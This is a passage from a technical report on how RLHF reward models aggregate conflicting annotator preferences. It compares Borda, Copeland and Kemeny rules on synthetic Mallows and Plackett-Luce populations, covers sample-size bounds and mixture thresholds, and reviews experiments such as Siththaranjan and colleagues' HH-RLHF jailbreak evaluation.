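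Both rules can neglect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training removes the information, even though the minority loses far more than the majority gains. Maximizing average utility would keep the information, but would also give more power to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous.

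Nash learning would also favor the majority's choice here. Its guarantee concerns average utility, but it uses only comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Borda recovers that order if individual differences are independent, follow the same distribution for every response and meet a mild technical condition. These conditions fit scattered differences in taste better than organized camps.

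Anyone testing with synthetic profiles therefore has to choose the target voting rule before training the model. On the five-annotator profile, the reward model's order B, A, C is entirely correct if the target is Borda, but has one of three pairs wrong if the target is Copeland or Kemeny.

Rankings alone don't determine which response has the highest average utility. Suppose the three annotators who favour A give it a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, and the other two give B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0. If the first group gives B a utility of 0.9, B's average is 0.94 and A's is 0.60, so B should win. If they give B 0.1 instead, its average falls to 0.46 and A should win, although the rankings are the same. A Mallows model generates only rankings, so an experimenter testing for average utility has to add the utilities separately.

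## When do synthetic profiles make voting rules disagree?

If every annotator's ranking comes from the same Mallows or Plackett-Luce model, the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules all return the same order once the sample is large enough. A reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs also returns that order, so an experimenter cannot tell from the data which rule it follows. To make the rules disagree, the experimenter has to mix groups with different central rankings, and only some mixtures produce disagreement.

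### Why one Mallows population cannot separate the rules

Number the responses 1 to m in central order, best first. Let p(d) be the probability that an annotator places a response above one that is d places below it in the central ranking. Recall that, for any φ below 1, p(d) is above one half and rises with d. With an unlimited number of annotators, the rest follows rule by rule:

1. Every majority agrees with the central ranking, so the Copeland rule returns it.
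2. For the same reason, no other ranking contradicts fewer judgments, so the Kemeny rule returns it too.
3. For Borda, compare response i with its neighbour i + 1. Response i has m − i responses below it and i − 1 above it, so its expected number of wins is the sum of p(1) to p(m − i), plus the sum of 1 − p(1) to 1 − p(i − 1). Response i + 1 has one fewer response below it and one more above. Subtracting its total cancels everything except p(i) + p(m − i) − 1. Both probabilities are above one half, so the difference is positive and response i comes out ahead.
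4. A reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs orders responses by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, so it also returns the central ranking.

With four responses and φ = 0.5, the expected numbers of wins are 2.27, 1.76, 1.24 and 0.73. The gap between the first two is p(1) + p(3) − 1 = 0.667 + 0.838 − 1 = 0.505. *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings* (Sima, Rana and Milenkovic, 2024) proves the same fact about Borda in terms of the responses' average positions, which follow the central order.

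### The property behind the agreement

The rules also agree on a single Plackett-Luce population, because a response with a larger weight is more likely to beat any given opponent. Both models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that items have an underlying order in which a higher item is at least as likely as a lower one to beat any given opponent (*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, 2015). *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that ranking items by average win rate recovers this order for any model with this property. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal prove that Bradley-Terry training and a version of Borda both converge to an optimal ranking under a condition broader than the Bradley-Terry assumption, so the rules can agree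 even on data that don't fit the reward model.

Copeland and Kemeny agree with each other under a weaker condition. According to *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking* (2018), if the pairwise majorities are strict and never form a cycle, the Kemeny ranking is unique and equal to the Copeland ranking.

The earlier profile of five annotators (three with the ranking A, B, C and two with B, C, A) falls between the two conditions. Its majorities form no cycle, so Copeland and Kemeny agree on A, B, C. But A beats C only 60% of the time, while B, which is lower in the majority order, beats C every time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, and Borda puts B first. A profile that separates the reward model from majority rule must contain such a violation, and one that separates Copeland from Kemeny must contain a tie or a cycle.

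Letting annotators differ in reliability makes a synthetic population more realistic, but it does not make Borda and pairwise majority disagree if the annotators share a central ranking. In every subgroup, the probability of preferring the item placed higher in the central ranking is above one half and rises with the distance between the two items in that ranking, so the same is true of the average across subgroups. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) studies such populations and gives a sample size at which Borda recovers the central ranking.

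The other option is to change the distance in the Mallows formula. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, consider every model in which rankings closer to the true one are more likely, without requiring the probability to fall geometrically with distance. They prove that, with enough votes, Copeland, Kemeny and Borda all recover the true ranking when distance is measured by swaps, by the footrule or by the largest displacement of any single item.

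### How many rankings does each rule need?

The rules can still disagree by chance in a small sample. The rankings of three annotators drawn from a Mallows model with φ = 0.5 form a majority cycle over three responses 3.1% of the time. Researchers can therefore use a single population to measure how quickly each rule recovers the central ranking, but not to determine which rule a reward model follows.

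Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer rankings than Kemeny to recover the whole central ranking with a given probability. They also construct another noise model in which the maximum-likelihood rule does not need the fewest rankings, so the result does not follow from Kemeny being the maximum-likelihood estimate alone. Because the result concerns the complete order, Borda can still be better at identifying the best response.

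For a fixed φ, the number of rankings each rule needs grows very differently with the number of responses m:

| Rule | Growth with m |
|---|---|
| Kemeny, Copeland and other rules that follow a complete, cycle-free majority order | log m, which no rule can improve on |
| Borda | At most m² log m according to Caragiannis and colleagues, improved to log m by Sima and colleagues |
| Plurality (most first places) | At least (1/φ)^m |

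The logarithm in the first row comes from counting the pairs that a sample could get wrong. The majority on any pair leads by at least (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) on average, however long the list is, so the chance of getting a given pair wrong falls exponentially with the number of annotators. The number of pairs grows only with the square of m.

At φ = 0.5, this argument guarantees a correct majority order with 95% probability from 123 annotators for ten responses and 208 for 100. (These are original calculations. The formula printed in the paper gives only 35 for ten responses, which is too few. It applies a standard inequality to votes scored +1 and −1 as if their range were 1 instead of 2. The growth rate is unaffected.)

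Plurality does badly because it counts only first places. With ten responses and φ = 0.5, only about three annotators in 1,000 put either of the two worst responses first. Ordering those two correctly with 95% probability takes roughly 8,000 annotators by plurality and about 20 by a direct majority vote between them. This matters for reward models trained only on each annotator's favourite from a fixed list.

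The Borda result applies directly to reward modelling. With complete rankings and unconstrained scores, a reward model needs exactly as many annotators as Borda does. The theorem by Sima and colleagues establishes the growth rate but is no guide to the actual number, because its constants are so large that it asks for millions of annotators even for ten responses at φ = 0.5. The true cost of using Borda is much smaller. With three responses at the same φ, Borda needs about 14% more annotators than a direct majority vote to order the top two equally reliably. (This is an original calculation based on a normal approximation.)

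Real annotators rarely rank every response. In *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020) let each annotator rank only a subset. They prove that a number of comparisons per pair proportional to log m is enough, and that no method can avoid this logarithmic growth. Showing people longer lists therefore reduces the number of annotators needed, but not the number of comparisons. If each pair of ten responses needs 123 comparisons, an experimenter could use 123 complete rankings, about 920 rankings of four responses, or 5,535 single pairs.

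Their model also differs from the ordinary Mallows model when only some of the responses are ranked. It samples a ranking of the subset as if the other responses did not exist, so in a list of two the better response wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart the two are in the full central ranking. At φ = 0.5, the best of ten responses beats the worst 67% of the time. If the simulation instead draws a complete ranking and reveals one pair from it, the best beats the worst 99% of the time. Anyone simulating pairwise labels needs to specify which method they use.

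Choosing comparisons adaptively can save many more comparisons. In *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014) recover the central ranking with a version of merge sort that compares only about m log m different pairs and repeats each comparison until the winner is clear. But this method doesn't compare every pair equally often, and a reward model trained on such uneven data can put its scores in the wrong order even when every majority is correct.

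### A 60/40 mixture

To separate the rules in a large sample, take the five-annotator profile and add noise. Suppose 60% of annotators follow a Mallows model with central ranking A, B, C and 40% follow one with central ranking B, C, A, both with φ = 0.3. (This mixture, the variations on it below and the figures computed from them are original calculations.)

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the noise-free case, with colours instead of responses, to argue that RLHF can overrule a majority.

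At φ = 0.3, a response beats the next one down in its group's central ranking with probability 0.769, and the first beats the last with probability 0.885. The pairwise results are:

| | First group (60%) | Second group (40%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.769 | 0.115 | 0.507 |
| A over C | 0.885 | 0.231 | 0.624 |
| B over C | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |

A beats both other responses, so A is the Condorcet winner, and Copeland and Kemeny rank the responses A, B, C. Borda ranks them B, A, C because it adds up each response's expected wins, which come to 0.507 + 0.624 = 1.13 for A, 0.493 + 0.769 = 1.26 for B and 0.61 for C.

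The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these shares are about 0.74 for A, 0.92 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first. It predicts that 54.6% of annotators prefer B to A, but 49.3% do.

### Why the disagreement disappears as noise rises

A keeps its majority over B only while

0.6 p(1) + 0.4 (1 − p(2)) > 0.5.

Substituting the formulas for p(1) and p(2) and multiplying out gives 1 − 4φ + 4φ² − φ³ > 0, which factors into (1 − φ)(1 − 3φ + φ²) > 0. For φ below 1, this holds only when φ is less than (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. For three responses, this threshold corresponds to a norm-φ of about 0.48.

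The majority switches from A to B because noise weakens the larger group's preference for A faster than the smaller group's preference for B. A and B are adjacent in the larger group's central ranking but at opposite ends of the smaller group's, and noise reverses adjacent items more often. At φ = 0.5, 67% of the larger group still prefer A to B, while 76% of the smaller group prefer B to A. The larger group therefore gives A a net lead of 20% of all annotators, but the smaller group gives B a net lead of 21%, so a narrow majority prefers B.

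| φ | Share who prefer A to B | Expected wins of A, B, C | Reward model's lead for B over A | Majority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 1.20, 1.40, 0.40 | 0.31 | A, B, C |
| 0.1 | 55.2% | 1.18, 1.36, 0.46 | 0.26 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | 50.7% | 1.13, 1.26, 0.61 | 0.18 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 1.09, 1.17, 0.74 | 0.12 | B, A, C |
| 0.8 | 49.7% | 1.03, 1.06, 0.91 | 0.04 | B, A, C |

The reward model's order is B, A, C in every row. In a group of three, the first response in the central ranking has an expected 1 + q wins, the second 1 and the third 1 − q, where q = p(1) + p(2) − 1. The totals for A, B and C are 1 + 0.2q, 1 + 0.4q and 1 − 0.6q. More noise makes q smaller, which brings the scores closer together without changing their order.

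Suppose a researcher raises φ step by step and records whether the reward model picks the Condorcet winner. The reward model makes the same choice throughout, but the Condorcet winner changes at φ = 0.38, so the model fails at every φ below that value and succeeds at every φ above it. The researcher could easily misread this as evidence that noisier annotators produce a better reward model.

The same thing happens with Plackett-Luce groups. If each group's weights fall by a constant factor from one response to the next, A beats B only when that factor is above 2 + √3 (about 3.73). Below that, all the rules choose B.

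### Group sizes and sampling error

Changing the group sizes shows how narrow the range of useful mixtures can be. If a share w of annotators has the central ranking A, B, C and the rest have B, C, A, Borda puts A first only when w is above two-thirds, whatever φ is. A has a majority over B when w is above

1/2 + φ / (2(1 + φ)²).

The rules disagree about the winner when the larger group's share of the annotators falls between two limits. These limits are 50% and 66.7% without noise, 58.9% and 66.7% at φ = 0.3, and 61.1% and 66.7% at φ = 0.5. The lower limit never rises above 62.5%, so a 65/35 mixture makes the rules disagree at every φ below 1, while a 55/45 mixture does so only when φ is below about 0.13.

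However, a disagreement that exists in the population may not show up in a sample. In the 60/40 mixture at φ = 0.3, A's majority is only 50.7%. A random sample of 1,000 annotators has a majority for A only about 68% of the time, and raising this to 95% takes about 12,500 annotators. At φ = 0.1, about 245 are enough. The 65/35 mixture has the same problem at high dispersion. At φ = 0.8, A's majority is 50.4%, and a sample would need about 44,000 annotators to show it 95% of the time.

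The two groups can also differ in how noisy they are. If the smaller group has φ = 0 and always returns B, C, A, then A keeps its majority only while the larger group's φ is below 0.2. If the larger group has φ = 0 instead, A keeps its majority however noisy the smaller group is. A majority of careless annotators can therefore lose to a careful minority under every rule.

### Choosing the central rankings

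It might seem that the rules would disagree most when the two groups disagree most. With three responses, a 60/40 split and φ = 0.3, this is not the case:

| Smaller group's central ranking | Swap distance from A, B, C | Majority order | Borda and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| B, A, C | 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| B, C, A | 2 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| C, A, B | 2 | A, B, C | A, C, B |
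| C, B, A | 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The voting rules always agree when the population is two camps with exactly opposite rankings, the same φ and unequal sizes. If the larger camp has share w, a response beats one d places below it in that camp's ranking with probability 1/2 + (2w − 1)(p(d) − 1/2). This probability is above one half and rises with d, so strong stochastic transitivity still holds. The smaller camp weakens the larger camp's preferences by the same proportion on every pair. This holds for any number of responses, so the most obvious simulation of a polarized population cannot show which rule a reward model follows.

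Distance alone is not a sufficient guide either. The centres B, C, A and C, A, B are both two swaps from A, B, C, but the first changes the winner and the other changes the runner-up. A change of runner-up matters less for reinforcement learning, which mostly promotes the top response.

If the experimenter picked the smaller group's centre at random from the six possible rankings, two of the six choices would make the rules disagree, and one of those would make them disagree about the winner. At any φ above 0.382, the rules would agree for all six. An average over random 60/40 mixtures could therefore suggest that the reward model nearly always agrees with the majority, when few of the mixtures could have revealed a disagreement.

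Longer lists make disagreement easier to produce. Suppose 75% of annotators have the central ranking A, B, C, D, E, F and 25% have B, C, D, E, F, A, with φ = 0.3 in both groups. A beats B by 57.9% to 42.1% and also beats every other response. But the second group's central ranking puts A last, while the first group's puts B second, so B wins an average of 4.00 of its five comparisons and A only 3.54. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, even though a sample of about 110 annotators would show a majority for A over B with 95% probability.

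In this larger example, the disagreement lasts until φ is about 0.61. At φ = 0.3, it occurs whenever the first group makes up between about 65% and 85% of the population, a much wider range than with three responses. An experimenter therefore has to vary group sizes, central rankings and dispersion together, and check that the chosen rules disagree before training. Someone who varies only one setting can miss the disagreement or conclude that it depends on noise alone.

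### Three groups and a majority cycle

With two groups and three responses, Copeland and Kemeny agreed in every example above because the majorities never formed a cycle. Three groups can produce one. Give a third of annotators each of the central rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, with the same φ. Two groups place A directly above B, and the third places B first and A last. The share of all annotators who prefer A to B is therefore

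(2p(1) + 1 − p(2)) / 3.

The share of annotators who prefer A to B is 66.7% without noise, 55.1% at φ = 0.3 and 50.6% at φ = 0.8. By symmetry, the same share prefers B to C and C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though every annotator has a consistent ranking. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. With equal groups, noise weakens the cycle but does not remove it for any φ below 1.

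The groups do not have to be the same size. A cycle exists as long as every group's share is below 1/2 − φ / (2(1 + φ)²), which is 50% without noise, 41.1% at φ = 0.3 and close to 37.5% as φ approaches 1. The larger group in the 60/40 mixture is always above this limit.

With equal groups, all three responses have the same Borda count, so the best-fitting reward model scores them equally. It predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, although each pair has a clear majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that randomness in training would probably leave one response slightly ahead, and reinforcement learning would then favour it for no good reason.

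Unequal groups are more useful for a test because they can make all three voting rules disagree in one profile. Suppose 40% of annotators have the central ranking A, B, C, 35% have B, C, A, and 25% have C, A, B, with φ = 0.1.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first response |
|---|---|
| A over B | 59.7% |
| B over C | 68.6% |
| C over A | 55.2% |

Each response wins one pairwise contest, so Copeland gives a three-way tie. Kemeny returns A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest majority, C over A. The expected wins are 1.04 for A, 1.09 for B and 0.87 for C, so Borda and an evenly trained reward model return B, A, C. If a reward model returned A, B, C on a large sample of this kind, it would differ from Borda, and the experimenter could look for the cause in the sampling of pairs, the labels or the network.

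## What have experiments with controlled preferences found?

The thresholds in the previous section assume unlimited data and a separate score for every response. An experiment could show what a real reward model does without either, but no published study appears to have trained a neural reward model on Mallows annotators while varying their dispersion or group sizes. The closest studies each include part of that experiment. One compares training losses on known preferences, another samples rankings from a Mallows model, and several train language models on labels with a built-in conflict.

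### Losses that imitate voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, tested whether a different training loss makes a reward model follow a different voting rule. Let d be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. They compared three losses:

- **Logistic**, the usual Bradley-Terry loss: log(1 + e^(−d/τ))
- **Soft Kemeny**: σ(−d/τ)
- **Soft Copeland**: −tanh(β(σ(d/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2)d²

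The settings τ and β control how sharply the losses distinguish a win from a defeat, and the term with λ stops the scores from growing without limit. With τ = β = 1 and λ = 0, the losses are:

| d | Logistic | Soft Kemeny | Soft Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.42 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| −6 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The logistic loss keeps growing as the model's scores contradict a label more strongly, so labels from outvoted annotators keep influencing the scores. The other two losses level off, so once the model scores one response far above the other, labels favoring the lower-scored response have almost no effect.

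An and colleagues tested the losses on 5, 7 or 9 items with four kinds of preferences: ordered utilities, sharply ordered utilities, near-ties and a majority cycle. They drew random labels from the resulting pairwise probabilities and fitted one free score per item. They checked whether the highest-scoring item was the Copeland winner and measured the swap distance between the fitted ranking and the Kemeny ranking.

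The logistic loss failed to find the Copeland winner in the cyclic and near-tie cases, and it produced rankings far from the Kemeny ranking in all four cases. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking, and Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority. In a second experiment, each comparison came from one of several hidden contexts with different utilities. As the mix of contexts varied, the logistic loss often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first, while Soft Kemeny always ranked it first.

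The second result is expected from the Borda theorem, but part of the first is puzzling. With ordered utilities and a large sample, Borda and Kemeny give the same ranking, so a fully trained logistic model should match the Kemeny ranking too. Its distance from that ranking in the ordered cases probably comes from limited samples or incomplete training, not from the voting rule. The cyclic case is also hard to interpret, because a symmetrical cycle has no single Copeland winner.

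The study used only hand-made preferences, so it had no dispersion parameter to vary. Because every item had its own independent score, the study also couldn't show how a neural network's shared parameters affect the outcome.

### Does Soft Copeland follow the Copeland rule?

An and colleagues prove that Soft Copeland gets the majority's direction right on any single pair. They also prove that, in the limit, a soft count of wins between the model's own scores becomes an ordinary count. Neither proof shows that training on all pairs together returns the Copeland order, and a short calculation suggests that it generally doesn't. (The analysis of both soft losses in this subsection is original, not a published result.)

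Suppose a share p of annotators prefers the first response in a pair. The two groups' labels partly cancel, which leaves a net weight of 2p − 1. A 60–40 majority therefore counts for a fifth as much as a unanimous one, whereas the Copeland rule counts them equally. If all pairs are equally common, two extremes are easy to work out:

1. When λ is very large, all the score gaps are small and the tanh term is almost a straight line. The best scores are then proportional to each response's wins minus its losses, which is the Borda order.
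2. When λ is close to zero, the gaps are large and the tanh term only registers which response is ahead. The lowest loss then goes to the ranking that overrules the smallest total margin, which is the Kemeny ranking.

In the earlier profile of five annotators (three with the ranking A, B, C and two with B, C, A), with τ = β = 1, B leads A by 0.12 when λ is 0.2, but A leads B by 0.41 when λ is 0.02. The order reverses at a λ of about 0.047. So λ, which seems to be included only for numerical stability, determines which response wins. This effect could easily go unnoticed in the experiments, because Kemeny also ranks a Condorcet winner first.

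Soft Kemeny does lead to the Kemeny ranking, but a run that stops too early returns the Borda order. The loss equals the average share of judgments contradicted by rankings drawn from a Plackett-Luce model whose log-weights are the scores divided by τ. That average can't be lower than the share contradicted by the best single ranking, so the loss keeps falling toward that limit as the scores spread further apart in the Kemeny order. In the five-annotator profile, the limit is 4/15. If training starts from equal scores, however, the first step moves each score in proportion to wins minus losses, which puts B ahead, and A takes first place only after the scores have spread out.

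### Mallows rankings with a second layer of noise

The agent-evaluation study by Lanctot and colleagues samples from a Mallows model directly. Its simulation has two levels:

1. Draw a true ranking of eight agents at random, then draw a ranking for each of 50 tasks from a Mallows model centred on it.
2. For each task, draw eight average scores between 0 and 100 and assign them to the agents in the order of that task's ranking. Each time an agent attempts the task, add normal noise with a standard deviation of 20.

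In each round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives one score for each agent, and updates its overall ranking. If tasks stand for annotators and agents for responses, the first level represents lasting differences of opinion and the second represents inconsistency from one judgment to the next. Neighbouring agents are about 11 points apart on average. At that gap, the better agent gets the higher score about 65% of the time.

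The study used φ = 0.3 and φ = 0.6, which for eight agents correspond to norm-φ values of about 0.19 and 0.49. The table gives the average error over 10,000 rounds. For all eight agents, the error is the swap distance as a share of all pairs. For the top three, the error also counts how many of the true top three are missing.

| Method | φ = 0.3, all eight | φ = 0.3, top three | φ = 0.6, top three |
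|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.049 |
| Proportional representation | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.037 |
| Elo | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.050 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.063 |
| Copeland | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.072 |

More dispersion made every method worse and changed which one was best. Proportional representation performed best when the dispersion φ was 0.6. It estimates a separate ranking for each task and combines them with a voting rule, whereas Elo pools all the wins and losses. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that estimating the rankings separately may explain the advantage. If the same holds for human feedback, recording which annotator gave each label would matter most when people disagree a lot.

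Some of the remaining error was unavoidable. With all 50 task rankings known exactly, the Kemeny ranking matched the true ranking in all 1,000 simulated profiles at φ = 0.3. At φ = 0.6, the true ranking scored as well as the Kemeny ranking on Kemeny's measure in only 822 profiles, and in the rest the sampled tasks favoured a different order.

All the tasks shared one central ranking, so the experiment measured how quickly each method recovers a ranking that the voting rules agree on in large samples. It wasn't designed to show which rule a method follows when groups conflict. The Plackett-Luce check, run at two noise levels, has the same limitation.

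The study also tested near-copies of agents, which can distort Borda counts. Adding eight near-copies to the original eight agents raised Elo's error on the top three from 0.009 to 0.017 and Copeland's from 0.018 to 0.040. Part of the increase probably comes from having fewer comparisons per pair, since 16 agents form 120 pairs instead of 28.

On real data from 57 Atari games, averaging raw scores went from one of the best methods to the worst, with an error of 0.242 on the top three, compared with 0.033 for Elo and 0.019 for Soft Condorcet Optimization. But Atari has no known true ranking, so the researchers measured error against the Kemeny ranking of the games instead. This choice favours Soft Condorcet Optimization, which minimizes a smooth version of the swap distance, much as Soft Kemeny does.

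The study ranks agents and does not train a reward model. Elo gives each agent its own rating and does not need to score unseen agents.

### Reward models trained on conflicting objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their Borda theorem on a simple artificial population in 2023. Each alternative was a number a between 0 and 1. Every annotator gave alternatives below 0.8 a utility of a. From 0.8 upward, a hidden coin flip in each comparison set the utility to either 2a or zero.

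The average utility of alternative a is a, so the best alternative on average is 1. The Borda count is instead highest just below 0.8. It equals a + 0.1 below 0.8 and a/2 + 0.05 above it, so it drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at the boundary and rises only to 0.55 at a = 1. (These formulas are original calculations from the published set-up.) The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, so the model preferred an alternative just below 0.8 to the more divisive ones above it, which have a higher average utility.

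Their second experiment used the language model Llama-2-7B and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of chatbot conversations. Annotators had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first the two objectives hardly conflicted, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour and the model could infer the objective from the prompt. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective.

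The trained models were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair had one safe response and one harmful response.

| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to Borda aggregation. That is plausible, but the experiment lacked the complete set of comparisons between responses needed to calculate a Borda order. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original labels only 63% of the time when it used the same objective, so the data contained a lot of noise as well as conflict. The mix was always half and half, so the study couldn't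 show how the result depends on group size.

The researchers also trained models that predict a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. The response explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together, so the method revealed the conflict even though the training data didn't identify the objective behind each label. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate (the 1st percentile of the range) cut the share of harmful choices to 13.4% in one version, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Ranking by the average of the same range gave 32.1% harmful choices, more than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from using the pessimistic estimate.

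### Later tests with simulated groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) comes closest to varying the weights of a mixture. It varied the ratio between two groups of users with conflicting preferences and trained a single reward model on each mix. When one group dominated, the model predicted the smaller group's preferences poorly, which is consistent with the theory. The two groups judged pairs of responses, so the experiment doesn't test Borda against majority rule, a comparison that requires at least three responses to the same prompt.

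*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gave three artificial types of user known reward functions based on the length of the text, and relabelled HH-RLHF with their choices. It then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B and measured how often they ordered responses by the average reward of the three types. Having a known target is a real advantage over human data. However, for each pair the researchers redrew the three users' answers until all three agreed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this multiplies the three users' odds, which is the same as adding their reward gaps. The agreed labels therefore follow a single Bradley-Terry model based on the sum of the rewards, and the conflict is gone before training starts. (This derivation is original.)

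*PrefMoE* (2026) compared two reward-learning models, one with a single shared encoder and one with several specialized parts, as the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100. The two did about equally well with 10 annotators, but the shared-encoder model was well behind by 100. The larger pools were also more diverse, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more annotators from the effect of more disagreement. An experiment with a Mallows population can, because the experimenter sets the number of annotators and their level of disagreement (φ) independently.

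Flipping labels at random is a simpler way to add disagreement. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) did this while training image generators with a version of DPO, and flipping 30% of the labels pushed one automatic measure of image quality below zero. The paper warns that random flips are unlike real minority opinions, which may depend, for example, on how difficult a comparison is.

Randomly flipping labels also doesn't help tell voting rules apart. It shrinks every majority by the same proportion, as a minority with exactly opposite rankings would, so it does not change the Borda, Copeland or Kemeny ranking as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

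*MiCRo* (2025) argues, citing Siththaranjan and colleagues, that a single reward function systematically underfits diverse preferences. It uses a mixture of Bradley-Terry models instead, with weights that depend on the prompt.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Results also depend on which comparisons annotators make. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated 100 items with normally distributed true values and allowed ties. They judged each way of choosing pairs by how closely the resulting estimates correlated with the true values.

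The best method tested, Swiss InfoGain, is based on Swiss chess tournaments, which pair players with similar results. In each round it gives priority to pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, as measured by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Bradley-Terry training on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer. Comparing all 4,950 possible pairs and counting wins also worked well, but needed more than 15,000 comparisons to come out clearly ahead.

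The saving may be smaller against a better-trained baseline. The published algorithm trains the Bradley-Terry model for only 20 gradient steps with a step size of 0.01. That is probably too few steps for the scores to converge in the runs with the fewest comparisons, where each item appears in about 10. At 20,000 comparisons, each item appears about 400 times, so the same 20 steps move the scores much further.

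Each item also has one true value, so the simulation includes no conflicting values. With real conflict, choosing uncertain pairs could change the winner. In the five-annotator profile, everyone prefers B to C, so a method that looks for uncertainty would soon stop asking about that pair. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a reward model ranks B first, but it ranks A first once the B–C pair is less than a third as common as each of the other two (an original calculation). An efficient way of collecting labels can therefore change the voting rule as well as the cost, and the simulation could not have shown this.

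### The missing experiment

Researchers have used the Mallows model in work related to reward modelling, but they have not trained a reward model on rankings sampled from it. Chen and colleagues sampled Mallows rankings to check their estimate of dispersion, taking the top and bottom items of each ranking as the chosen and rejected responses. In a separate synthetic experiment, they trained a policy to choose among five options, but the 16 comparisons they used came from random rewards, not Mallows rankings. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* fitted a Mallows model only after training, to compare the resulting language models. The central ranking was the same in all 1,000 refits on resampled data, which shows that the estimate was stable but not that the Mallows model described the rankings well.

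Dong and colleagues studied reward learning on synthetic preferences, but they varied how much detail in each response was available to the model, not how much the annotators disagreed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) presents 18 open problems in areas that include aggregating diverse preferences.

Several predictions in the earlier sections therefore remain untested on neural reward models. In the 60/40 mixture, B's lead over A at φ = 0.8 is only 0.04. A small training error could reverse it, and nobody has measured how often that happens. A network that scores A, B and C with the same parameters might also start ranking A first at a group size other than the calculated two-thirds, and that size might change as φ rises.

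The effect of similar prompts is also unknown, because no published experiment varies prompt similarity while keeping the annotators' rankings fixed. Similar prompts might make the reward model's ranking match the Borda count again, even with one label per pair.

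## Does one central ranking describe how real annotators disagree?

A single Mallows model assumes that all annotators share one central ranking and depart from it at random. This assumption is plausible when one response is clearly better than another, but it fits poorly when people want different things from a chatbot. Feedback data suggest that people often do, though few datasets contain enough judgments of the same responses to test the model directly.

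### What the assumption predicts

If a single Mallows model is right, a large sample of annotators should show four things:

| Prediction | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| The central ranking is the most common one, and rankings become rarer with each swap away from it. | A distant ranking is more common than the rankings between it and the centre. |
| Majorities form no cycle. | Most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. |
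| People agree more about responses that are farther apart in the central ranking. | The best and worst responses divide people more than two neighbours do. |
| Who the annotators are has no bearing on how they depart from the centre. | Annotators from one country tend to move the same response up. |

The earlier profile of five annotators (three with the ranking A, B, C and two with B, C, A) contradicts the first and third predictions. But its majorities form no cycle, so a researcher who checked only for cycles would miss both contradictions.

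Pairwise totals can also hide a divided population. Suppose two camps of unequal size have opposite central rankings, and the members of each vary around their own centre with the same φ, between 0 and 1. Their combined totals would still match the second and third predictions. Only complete rankings, or several answers from the same people, would reveal the two camps.

### The case for one centre

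Mallows explained his model by saying that annotators make mistakes, which is reasonable for many prompts. If one summary is accurate and another invents a fact, an annotator who prefers the second has probably overlooked the error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticize human feedback data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but they accept that stable preferences probably support many judgments in which one response is clearly better.

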